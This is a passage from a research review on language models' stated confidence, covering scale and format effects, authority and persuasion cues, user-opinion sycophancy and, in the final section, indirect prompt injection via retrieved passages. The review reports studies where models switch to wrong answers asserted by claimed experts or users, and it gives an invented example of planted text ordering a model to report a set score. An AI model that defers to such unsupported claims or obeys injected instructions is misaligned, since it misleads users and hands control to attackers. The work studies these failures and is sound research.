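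The bunching makes the correlations hard to interpret. Suppose that all replies of 90 or above had been one number and all the lower replies another. With a share $p$ of low replies, the highest rank correlation such a score could reach with a score that has no ties is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is 0.125, which gives 0.57, so even a perfectly consistent model would have missed the pass mark of 0.60. The real replies took more than two values and the other formats also had ties, so 0.57 isn't the true limit for this audit, but 0.60 was still a demanding target for scores this compressed. The labels had a similar problem in one model, the 7B base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. It used essentially only CERTAIN and NO_IDEA.

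Ceiling effects probably don't explain the whole failure, because they pull a correlation towards zero, and the correlation between numbers and passes was slightly negative (95% interval −0.111 to −0.030). Differences between models could have produced the negative sign if the models that stated the highest numbers also passed most often. Ghosh and colleagues report only one correlation per pair of formats and don't separate it by model. They also don't report whether each model gave the same answer in every format, so these can't strictly be counted as shifts in confidence with the answer unchanged.

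### A pass is a decision

Answering or passing depends on the payoffs as well as on confidence. If a model's answer has a probability $c$ of being right, answering under the audit's rules earns an average of

$$c\cdot 1+(1-c)\cdot(-2)=3c-2$$

points. That beats the zero for passing when $c$ is above 2/3. For a general penalty $\lambda$, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put the break-even point at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A model that followed this rule would answer at 0.70 and at 0.99 alike, so the choice would tell a researcher only which side of 2/3 the confidence fell on. Even a consistent model would then have an imperfect correlation between its numbers and its choices.

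The rule can't explain passing after stating 90% confidence, though. At a 90% chance of being right, answering earns 0.7 points on average and passing earns none. Either the stated number was higher than the model's actual confidence, or the model didn't apply the payoffs.

Models often fail to apply the payoffs. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points and found that models still answered nearly everything and that their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.51, but at a penalty of 10, a model needs a confidence of 0.91 to justify answering. At penalties of 10 or more, only 19% of GPT-5-nano's choices to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost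 no difference.

These models answered when passing was the better choice given their stated confidence, while the Qwen2.5 models often passed when answering was better. In both cases, the mismatch may come from poor decision-making rather than unstable confidence. The link between stated confidence and choice isn't always this weak. Kumaran asked models for their confidence and later let them withhold the answer, and stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness. For labelled classes, the AUROC was higher for the choice by a median of 0.13 across eight combinations of model and question set. That experiment had no stated payoffs, so the models didn't have to work out a break-even point.

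### Closer agreement in other models

Comparing numbers with labels avoids the problem of payoffs, and the Qwen2.5 result looks like an extreme case in that comparison. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) kept the model's answer fixed and asked the confidence question in seven versions. Three used different numeric ranges, others swapped "probability" for "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain". On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores for one answer had an average standard deviation of 0.087 across the versions. When the researchers instead reworded the prompt that elicits the answer, and compared only equivalent answers, the average standard deviation was 0.014.

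Most of the disagreement came from the phrases. Scores from different numeric ranges and key words correlated better with one another than with scores from the phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were also less consistent than larger ones. The Qwen2.5 audit switched small models from numbers to labels, so it tested the conditions where agreement is weakest.

Frontier models give much more consistent scores when the request changes only slightly. *Look It Up* (2025) compares two nearly equivalent requests for a score on the same 0-to-1 scale, using 100 queries. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. These are ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

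*I-CALM* (2026) reports another stable result, for GPT-4o mini on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity. The model stated its confidence from 0 to 1, from 0 to 20, from 0 to 100 or as a percentage. ECE stayed between 0.38 and 0.41, and the correlation with token confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. The formats performed about equally well overall on these measures, but they may have ranked individual answers differently.

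### Changing the numeric scale

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested numeric scales more thoroughly. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model answered and then rated its confidence as a whole number between a lower bound $l$, described as no confidence at all, and an upper bound $u$, described as absolute certainty. The researchers converted each reply $c$ to

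$$\hat c=\frac{c-l}{u-l}$$

On the usual 0–100 scale, no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three favourites made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied 100 to 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. (Example scores in a prompt can cause bunching too, as Zhang and colleagues found when all their examples had the same score.)

The main outcome is metacognitive sensitivity, which is another name for discrimination. Dai and Wang measure it with meta-d′, which comes from research on human perception. They count a reply as high confidence if $\hat c$ exceeds a cut-off $t$ of 0.9 or 0.95. If $H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence, $F$ the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

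$$\text{meta-}d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

A model that gives high confidence to 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones has a meta-d′ of 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37. If the two percentages were equal, meta-d′ would be zero.

The efficiency ratio $M_{\text{ratio}}$ is meta-d′ divided by d′. In studies of people, d′ measures performance on the task, so the ratio shows how much of a person's ability to tell things apart is reflected in their confidence. Dai and Wang instead compute d′ from the same confidence scores as meta-d′, at a different cut-off. Their ratio is therefore better suited to comparing scales than to measuring how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

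These are the results for the models with the highest and lowest ratios on the standard scale, averaged over the three sets of questions:

| Scale | GPT-5.2 meta-d′ | GPT-5.2 ratio | Qwen3-30B meta-d′ | Qwen3-30B ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| 0–5 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 0–20 | 1.92 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| 60–100 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 0–97 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
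| 0–73 | 1.71 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 3–38 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, including a seventh that the researchers added for this comparison. A plausible reason is that models spread their replies more evenly on it. On the general-knowledge questions, the entropy of GPT-5.2's replies rose from 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale to 2.85 on the 0–20 scale, equivalent to going from about three equally common replies to about seven. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so the models were probably giving mostly the same answers. The 0–20 scale's advantage is modest, and *I-CALM* reports the same ECE of 0.41 for GPT-4o mini on the 0–20 and 0–100 scales.

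Raising the lower bound to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 made every model's results worse. Part of the loss may come from the fixed cut-off for high confidence. GPT-5.2's most common reply was 95, which converts to 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but only 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so the same reply would no longer count as high confidence. Meta-d′ could therefore change even if the model gave the same numbers as before.

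But GPT-5.2 didn't repeat them. Dai and Wang also report utilization, the share of the range that the middle 90% of replies covers. For GPT-5.2, utilization fell from 12.4% on the 0–100 scale, or about 12 points, to 7.2% on the 60–100 scale, or about 3 points, where the model had been told that 60 meant no confidence at all.

The odd ranges tested whether models take the bounds into account or simply prefer round numbers. The models stayed within the bounds most of the time, but a large share of their replies were still familiar numbers. GPT-5.2 gave multiples of five in 94.2% of its replies on the 0–100 scale, 76.8% on 0–73 and 58.3% on 3–38, where only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five. On the 3–38 scale, between 8.6% and 21.2% of each model's replies overshot the permitted range by more than 5% of its width. Even changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered the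 ratio by 0.02 for every model.

### Rating rival answers one at a time

A confidence question usually names a single answer, which is also a choice of format. Kim and Kang note that whose answer the prompt supplies can also matter. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had a model write rival answers to its own, called distractors, and rate its confidence in each in a separate prompt. If the answers exclude one another, at most one is right, so coherent probabilities can't sum to more than 100%. In their example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

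Researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidate answers each. The model's total confidence across the ten candidates often exceeded 1, and its mean and median were higher on questions the model got wrong. Many of those questions had totals near zero, so the model sometimes rejected every candidate, but others had very high totals. The confidence scores were P(True), read from token probabilities, so the result doesn't directly establish the same pattern for confidence that a model states.

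Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility: a model that knows little about a topic becomes more confident in a claim because the claim is in its prompt. They suppose that suggestibility inflates confidence in all rival answers to a question by about the same factor, and they estimate this factor by the total. Dividing by the total then removes the inflation. If $f(a_0)$ is confidence in the model's own answer and $f(a_1),\dots,f(a_k)$ are its confidences in mutually exclusive rivals,

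$$f_{\text{norm}}(a_0)=\frac{f(a_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\;f(a_0)+f(a_1)+\dots+f(a_k)\bigr)}$$

The full method also gives less weight to rivals that overlap with one another or don't contradict the original answer. In this invented example, a model gives 0.90 to its answer to each of two questions:

| | Own answer | First rival | Second rival | Total | Normalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
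| Unfamiliar topic | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.45 |

Both answers have a confidence of 0.90 in the first column, so they can't be told apart from that column alone. The second 0.90 means little, because the model would also have given 0.70 to an incompatible rival.

Suggestibility is only one explanation that fits the results. The model may also be rating whether a claim is plausible rather than whether it is correct, and hard questions tend to have more plausible wrong answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also use correctness as a stand-in for knowledge, although a model can guess correctly or firmly hold a misconception. They point out that the high totals can be rational, because a user who mentions a claim may have some reason to believe it. That defence is weaker here because the model wrote the rival claims itself, although the rating prompt may not reveal this.

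Asking for several guesses and their probabilities in one prompt lets the model make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency without fixing it. For Qwen3-8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.604 on the trivia questions, compared with 0.853 for separate ratings divided by their total.

### Changes of scale and changes of ranking

Changing the format of the question can distort a model's stated confidence in different ways, and only some of these distortions are reversible. In another invented example, a researcher uses four formats to ask how confident a model is in its answers, and the model gives the same four answers each time.

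| Format | Right answer A | Right answer B | Wrong answer C | Wrong answer D | Mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Lower scores | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Merged scores | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reordered scores | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The lower scores reflect only a change of scale. With enough questions whose answers are known, a researcher can recover the original probabilities by fitting a monotone correction, a rule that maps each score to a new one without reversing their order. But the correction is specific to that format, and a program that applied it to another format could produce badly wrong probabilities.

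Such a rule can't repair the merged scores, because it must give A, B and C the same new value. It also can't repair the reordered scores, because it would have to put C below A and B even though C has the highest score. The reordering doesn't change the mean, so a study that compares only average confidence would miss it.

Rank correlation ignores pure changes of scale, so the low values in the Qwen2.5 audit must come from merged scores, reordering or changed answers. The standard deviations that Xia and colleagues report combine these effects with changes of scale. For example, they count "Almost certain" as 0.95, so a model that moves from a stated 100% to that phrase adds to the deviation even if the order of its answers stays the same. Dai and Wang give AUROC only for the 0–100 scale, so it is unclear how much of the loss on the 60–100 scale a correction could undo.

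Dividing the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in rival answers can restore distinctions that a monotone correction can't, because the divisor varies by question. On the trivia questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853, again using P(True).

Correcting the scale alone can make weak scores look good. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the label scores and compared them with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions of which the models got 28% right. The labels had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068. But they had only half the resolution, which measures how far accuracy at different confidence levels departs from overall accuracy:

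$$\text{resolution}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{acc}_b-\bar a)^2$$

Here $\bar a$ is overall accuracy. The labels scored 0.032, and sampled agreement scored 0.064. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated label score never rose above 0.50, so a program that accepted only answers scoring above 0.50 would have rejected every answer, right or wrong.

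## Tests with authority, agreement and persuasion

Unlike a change of scale or wording, a user's remark such as "my doctor says it's B" points to a particular answer, so the model may change its answer, its confidence or both. The remark may also be good evidence, in which case the model's confidence should change.

In an early study, *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Kaitlyn Zhou, Dan Jurafsky and Tatsunori Hashimoto added 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or sourcing, such as "I'm sure it's" and "Wikipedia says it's", to question prompts. Accuracy varied widely with the expression, and expressions of high certainty led to lower accuracy than expressions of doubt. Many later studies of authority also measure answers or the probabilities of answer options. These results are only indirect evidence about stated confidence, because a model can change its answer and state the same confidence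 as before.

### Endorsements by experts and novices

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested how much an endorser's rank matters. The researchers gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, and added one line of the form "A Professor thinks the answer is B", with no reasons. Each question appeared once without an endorsement, four times with the right answer endorsed and four times with a wrong answer endorsed. The endorsers had four ranks, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

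The researchers measured accuracy, the share of answers that stayed the same, and the entropy of the probabilities $p_k$ that the model gave to the options:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and highest when the options are equally likely. It comes from token probabilities, and the models never stated a confidence. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where it got 54.3% right without an endorsement:

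| Endorser | Accuracy change, right answer endorsed | Accuracy change, wrong answer endorsed | Answers unchanged, wrong answer endorsed | Entropy change, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points | 80.0% | +0.131 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | −3.3 | 79.7% | +0.110 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | 75.8% | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | 38.6% | −0.261 |

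The model can't be sure whether a physician's endorsement is right, so whether its deference is a fault depends on how often physicians are right. If they are right with probability $r$, deferring to them raises accuracy when $38.1r>35.6(1-r)$, or when $r$ is above about 0.48. Most people would expect a physician to be right more often than that on a medical exam.

Mammen and colleagues interpret the lower entropy after a physician endorses a wrong answer as growing confidence in errors. They may be right, but the average covers every question, not just the 61% on which the model changed its answer. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is most probable, so it would also fall if the model became surer of the right answer.

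A first-year student's endorsement of the right answer lowered accuracy more than the same student's endorsement of a wrong one, perhaps because the model treated a novice's opinion as evidence against the answer. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, the student's endorsement raised accuracy by 6.2 points when the endorsed answer was right and by 18.1 points when it was wrong. The added sentence must have changed something besides how the model weighed the student's opinion, so comparisons with the plain prompt are hard to interpret. Comparisons between ranks are safer because the sentence has the same form each time. When the endorsed answer was wrong, replacing the student with a physician lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 24.4 points.

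Measuring confidence in each option separately is more informative than measuring entropy. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once with the question alone and once with a false claim from a user presented as an expert, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct". The researchers recorded every model's answers and, for most of the models, token confidence in the right option and in the wrong option the user had asserted.

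| Model | Gave the asserted wrong answer | Mean change, right option | Mean change, asserted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | −0.01 | +0.02 |

These averages include all 1,302 questions, whether or not the answer changed. Most of GPT-4's increase came from questions where it changed its answer. On the 698 questions where it switched from a right answer to the asserted one, its confidence in the asserted option rose by an average of 0.918, which accounts for 0.49 of the 0.69 in the table. Most of the rest probably comes from another 222 questions, where GPT-4 switched from a different wrong answer to the asserted one.

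Celebi and colleagues also divided each model's log-scores by a constant between 1 and 5 before computing probabilities. A larger constant flattens the probabilities, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 is far too large to come from their constants, which were 2.0 and 2.5.

Models that resist users who claim expertise may still defer to other authorities. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", with a wrong answer in place of X. This study also measured the models' answers, not their stated confidence. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without it. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had a smaller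 effect when it came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert. This fits the researchers' finding that partly separate internal directions govern the two responses.

### When a strong cue changes the answer

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested the components of a persuasive note separately. The tests used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and 300 questions that it had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. Each note named the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. Ni measured the error rate but not confidence.

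| Advice in the prompt | Position | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.9% |
| Hedged note from another participant | After the options | 6.6% |
| Assertive note from the session organiser | After the options | 49.9% |
| The organiser's note with a false argument | Before the question | 90.0% |

The last step changes both the argument and the position, and their effects interact. Averaged over speakers and tones, a bare note caused the most errors when it came after the options (21.7%, compared with 10.9% at the end of the system message). A note with a false argument caused the most errors just before the question (67.2%, compared with 40.4% after the options). Moving the note from the system message to the top of the user's message changed the error rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

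Source and tone had large effects too. Attributing the note to the organiser or a named professor, instead of another participant, raised error by about 10 points when the note was bare and 25 when it included an argument. An assertive tone raised error by 16 and 27 points, respectively, compared with a hedged one. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a different result for 23 models under pressure from peers. The models changed their answers when peers gave a reason, but treated professed confidence as suspect. That study also measured answers. The results may be compatible, because Ni's hedged speaker admits to being unsure. The gap between tones may therefore come from the models giving little weight to an admission of doubt, rather than giving extra weight to certainty.

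Error rates this high make changes in confidence harder to measure. If a cue changes nine answers in ten, an analysis of unchanged answers covers only a tenth of the questions, and an average over all the answers can hide the changes. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* reports that, in cases where peer pressure turned a right answer into a wrong one, the right answer had a token probability of 0.90 before the pressure and the wrong answer had one of 0.92 afterwards. A researcher who recorded only the model's confidence in its chosen answer would see a rise of 0.02 and could miss that every answer had changed.

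In the same study, repeating a wrong answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone moved the model in 91.6% of cases, while a single named speaker moved it in 51.3%. Some of what looks like deference to authority may therefore be a tendency to reproduce text from the prompt, which would especially affect token confidence.

### How far advice should move a model

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) built an experiment that makes it easy to compute how much a model should respond to advice, and so to judge whether its response is excessive. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. In a neutral version, the prompt hid the adviser's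 answer. The prompt also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its accuracy and its answer.

They measured whether the model changed its answer and its token confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, but didn't ask it to state its confidence. They tracked confidence in the option the model chose first, even if it later chose the other. Both scores therefore refer to the same option and no questions are dropped, but after a switch the second score measures confidence in an answer the model has rejected.

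Suppose the model has confidence $c$ in its answer and the adviser is right with probability $a$. If the model is right, the adviser disagrees with probability $1-a$; if the model is wrong, the adviser disagrees with probability $a$. By Bayes' rule, confidence after a disagreement should be

$$c'=\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a)+(1-c)a}$$

and after an agreement

$$c'=\frac{ca}{ca+(1-c)(1-a)}$$

If a model's confidence is 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 0.56/0.62, or 0.90. The two changes are the same size in log-odds, but in probability the fall is 0.17 and the rise is only 0.10. A model whose confidence falls more after disagreement than it rises after agreement may therefore be behaving correctly, so a fair test compares each change with the one an ideal observer would make.

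When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's changes in confidence averaged 2.58 times the ideal size after opposing advice and 1.095 times after supporting advice. In the example, these ratios would lower confidence from 0.80 to 0.37 after disagreement, which is enough to switch the answer, and raise it from 0.80 to 0.91 after agreement.

The ratio of 2.58 is rough because it averages over separate trials, and a trial whose ideal change is close to zero can produce a huge ratio. It also depends on the researchers' choice to divide the logits by 3.3, which they made to calibrate the model's first answers. A different divisor would have made every later change in log-odds larger or smaller.

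Gemma's answer switches are firmer evidence. By the disagreement formula, an ideal observer changes its answer only when its confidence $c$ is below the adviser's accuracy $a$. When the adviser was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.77. At 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96.

The formula treats the adviser's mistakes as unrelated to the model's, although the prompt said that both models had trained on the same dataset. But the researchers had set the difficulty so that the model would be right about 75% of the time, and when the adviser is less accurate than the model, shared mistakes make its disagreement weaker evidence. Shared mistakes therefore can't justify switching to the answer of an adviser who is right 50% to 70% of the time.

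### A rise in confidence with no change of answer

Showing the model its own first answer had a large effect in the other direction. These are the average differences between Gemma's confidence in its first choice and the ideal:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Supporting | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Opposing | −0.300 | +0.086 |

Neutral advice should ideally leave confidence unchanged, so the +0.210 means that confidence rose by 21 percentage points. It rose even though the prompt contained no new information about the city and the model kept all its answers. This figure measures token confidence, however. In Kim and Kang's tests, giving models their own answers back hardly changed their stated confidence.

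Two biases partly offset each other in the bottom right cell. Seeing its own answer made Gemma too confident, and the opposing advice lowered its confidence too much, so the result was fairly close to the ideal. A study that tested only this condition would have made Gemma appear to weigh advice sensibly.

Repetition could explain some of the rise, because the scoring context already contains the letter the model is about to produce. Kumaran and colleagues tested for copying by asking the model which of two numbers was even and showing it a wrong answer presented as its own. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't copying blindly. But this task is trivial, and a model could correct obvious mistakes while still copying when it is unsure.

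In a second, more persuasive check, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, and Gemma changed its mind about as often as when it saw no answer (33.2% and 31.3%). The researchers conclude that the model favours an answer because it is its own. In Ni's experiments with Qwen3.5-27B, however, attribution made almost no difference. Replaying the model's full correct solution before a bare wrong note cut the note's effect by 22.3 points when the solution appeared as the model's own and by 22.2 points when it appeared as another participant's. This may be because Qwen saw a worked argument, which can deserve the same weight whoever wrote it, while Gemma saw only a letter. Replaying a faulty solution also made Qwen harder to correct. A bare note with the right answer corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers when it saw no earlier solution, but only 23.3% when it saw its own faulty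 one.

### A user's opinion as evidence

Models aren't told how accurate real users are. This makes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to someone who may know something. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue that a rational listener should treat a user's opinion as evidence, and that studies overstate sycophancy if they count every shift towards the user.

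Their outcome is a stated probability. A model gives the chance that a conversation will end in a certain way, that an action is moral, or that people in a given country would find a behaviour acceptable. The prompt contains no opinion, the opinion of a named third person, or the same opinion in the user's own voice ("I believe"). The shift from no opinion to the third person's opinion measures how the model responds to anyone's view. The further shift when the user takes that person's place measures deference to the user in particular. The researchers report both in log-odds:

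| Model | Total shift | Third person's opinion | Further shift for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The two parts don't add up exactly to the total for every model. If GPT-4o mini started at a probability of 0.60, its average shifts would take it to 0.67 when a third person gives the opinion and 0.69 when the user does. The third person's opinion produces most of the 0.09 rise, but without that middle condition the whole rise would look like sycophancy. From the same starting point, Llama 3.2 1B would end at about 0.59 with the third person and 0.83 with the user, which is much harder to defend.

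The comparison with a third person is imperfect. Atwell and colleagues expected that mentioning only one outside opinion might hint at what the user thinks, in which case the values in the last column are too small. They could also be too large, because a user may know more about the matter than a stranger with a randomly chosen first name. The comparison also doesn't test whether the response to the stranger was reasonable.

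A second measure in *BASIL* tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Besides the opinion, the prompt contains a piece of evidence $E$ about the case. The model states its prior probability for the outcome $X$, and how likely $E$ would be if $X$ were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability it should state once it has seen $E$:

$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

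In an invented case, the prior is 0.50 and the two likelihoods are 0.60 and 0.30, so Bayes' rule gives a target of 0.67. If adding the user's opinion raises a model's stated probability from 0.60 to 0.68, the model moves closer to the target, but a rise from 0.75 to 0.83 takes it further away. In the experiments, when GPT-4o mini had already overshot its target and then moved towards the user, its root mean square error grew by 0.097. When it had fallen short, moving towards the user cut the error by 0.104. The average change over all cases was only −0.012 because the increases and decreases nearly cancel out.

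The target leaves out the user's opinion itself, so it doesn't show how far a trustworthy user should move the model, and a justified shift past the target would count as an error. The advice experiment fills this gap by stating the adviser's accuracy, but it measures token confidence. Asking the model to state its confidence in that experiment would allow a comparison with a proper Bayesian benchmark.

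Training can remove most of the extra influence users have on a model while reducing its overall suggestibility much less. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent probabilities, the additional shift for the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120. But the shift for the third person rose from −0.042 to 0.657, so the total fell only to 0.776.

How sure the model was beforehand should matter too. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each question from seven models and used the entropy of those answers to measure uncertainty. They then suggested a new, wrong option and recorded whether the model switched. On economics questions, the models switched in 10.1% of cases on average when the samples had been unanimous and in 37.6% when they hadn't. The gap was smaller on medical diagnosis, 29.0% against 39.6%.

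Guo and colleagues call it pure sycophancy when a model switches its answer after giving the same one in every sample. I'm less sure of that label if the questions are hard, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency is no reason to ignore advice. High confidence clearly doesn't prevent switching. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026), which also measured changed answers, reports that under aggressive group pressure a model still complied in over 60% of cases when its confidence margin was close to the maximum.

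### Stated confidence under repeated persuasion

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* is one of the few persuasion studies that ask models for their confidence. Six models answered yes-or-no questions on general facts, medical research and hate speech, then received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote the messages, which used repetition or appeals to logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask for only a yes or no, and determined the answer from the probability of the first token. In one version of the experiment, the models also gave a confidence score from 0 to 5 with their answers.

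Stated confidence stayed high on questions where the model kept its answer to the end. On questions where the model eventually changed its answer, stated confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell with each message until the change. The separate check shows that the model was still giving its original answer during those falls, so they are the closest this group of experiments comes to measuring a shift in stated confidence with the answer unchanged.

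In Tran's conversations, stated confidence fell even when the user only asked again, which is a reason for caution. Conversation length can't fully explain this, because the answers that held went through just as many messages without a similar fall. But the researchers sorted the questions by outcome, and the answers that held had also started with higher confidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the decline was due to persuasion. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, has hardly any decline to study because 82.5% of its changes came after the first message.

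Authority had no consistent effect in these conversations. When the persuader had a supervisory role, Llama 3.3 70B resisted on 31.6% of general-knowledge questions, down from 45.3% without the role. Mistral 7B resisted on 27.4%, up from 8.9%.

Asking the models for a confidence score also changed how well they resisted persuasion. Averaged over the persuasion strategies, resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell in every condition. Mistral 7B's resistance often rose, including from 4.7% to 28.1% against the basic messages on the medical questions.

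The researchers suggest that stating a confidence may bring out doubts that would otherwise stay hidden, or that producing the score may interfere with keeping the same answer. Asking for an irrelevant number instead, such as a rating of how long the question is, would help distinguish these explanations. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who adds a confidence question to a persuasion test can't assume that the models would have given the same answers without it.

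## Tests with claims and instructions placed in retrieved text

A claim can also reach a model through a document that neither the user nor the operator wrote. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks the passages in a collection that best match a question, and the system pastes them into the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, write this as

$$(\hat a,\hat c)=f_\theta\bigl(q,\{p_1,\dots,p_k\}\bigr)$$

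where $q$ is the question, $p_1,\dots,p_k$ are the passages, $\hat a$ is the answer and $\hat c$ is the stated confidence. The model $f_\theta$ receives the question and the passages together, so a passage can change the answer, the confidence or both. Labels such as "Context" and "Question" usually mark the parts of the prompt, but the model reads them as one sequence of tokens. Anyone who can edit a page in the collection can therefore put text in front of the model without touching the user's message. When someone does this to divert the model from its task, security researchers call it indirect prompt injection.

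Four kinds of added text call for different responses. The examples below are invented and concern a question about the year a bridge opened.

| Added text | Example | Reasonable effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | A city record with the correct year | It rises |
| Irrelevant passage | A soup recipe | None |
| False claim | A travel page with a wrong year | It falls if the page contradicts the answer and looks reliable |
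| Instruction about confidence | A line that orders the model to report a particular score | None |

An attacker could plant either a false claim about the bridge or an instruction to report a certain score, but the instruction carries no evidence about the answer. It also differs from the system prompts that told models how cautious to be, because an operator may have a legitimate reason to set a reporting rule, while someone who writes a web page has no standing to set one.

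### Irrelevant and conflicting passages

Liu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets. With three passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. To find out which kinds of passage made calibration worse, they gave two of the models a passage supporting the correct answer, either alone or with two extra passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra passages were both irrelevant, both on the same topic but without the answer, or both in support of a wrong answer.

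Contradictory passages hurt calibration most. Averaged over two sets of questions, ECE rose by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, while mean stated confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. Because these models are overconfident, a rise in ECE without a change in confidence mostly reflects a fall in accuracy. The contradictory passages didn't steer average confidence, but it should have fallen because the prompt now contained sources that disagreed.

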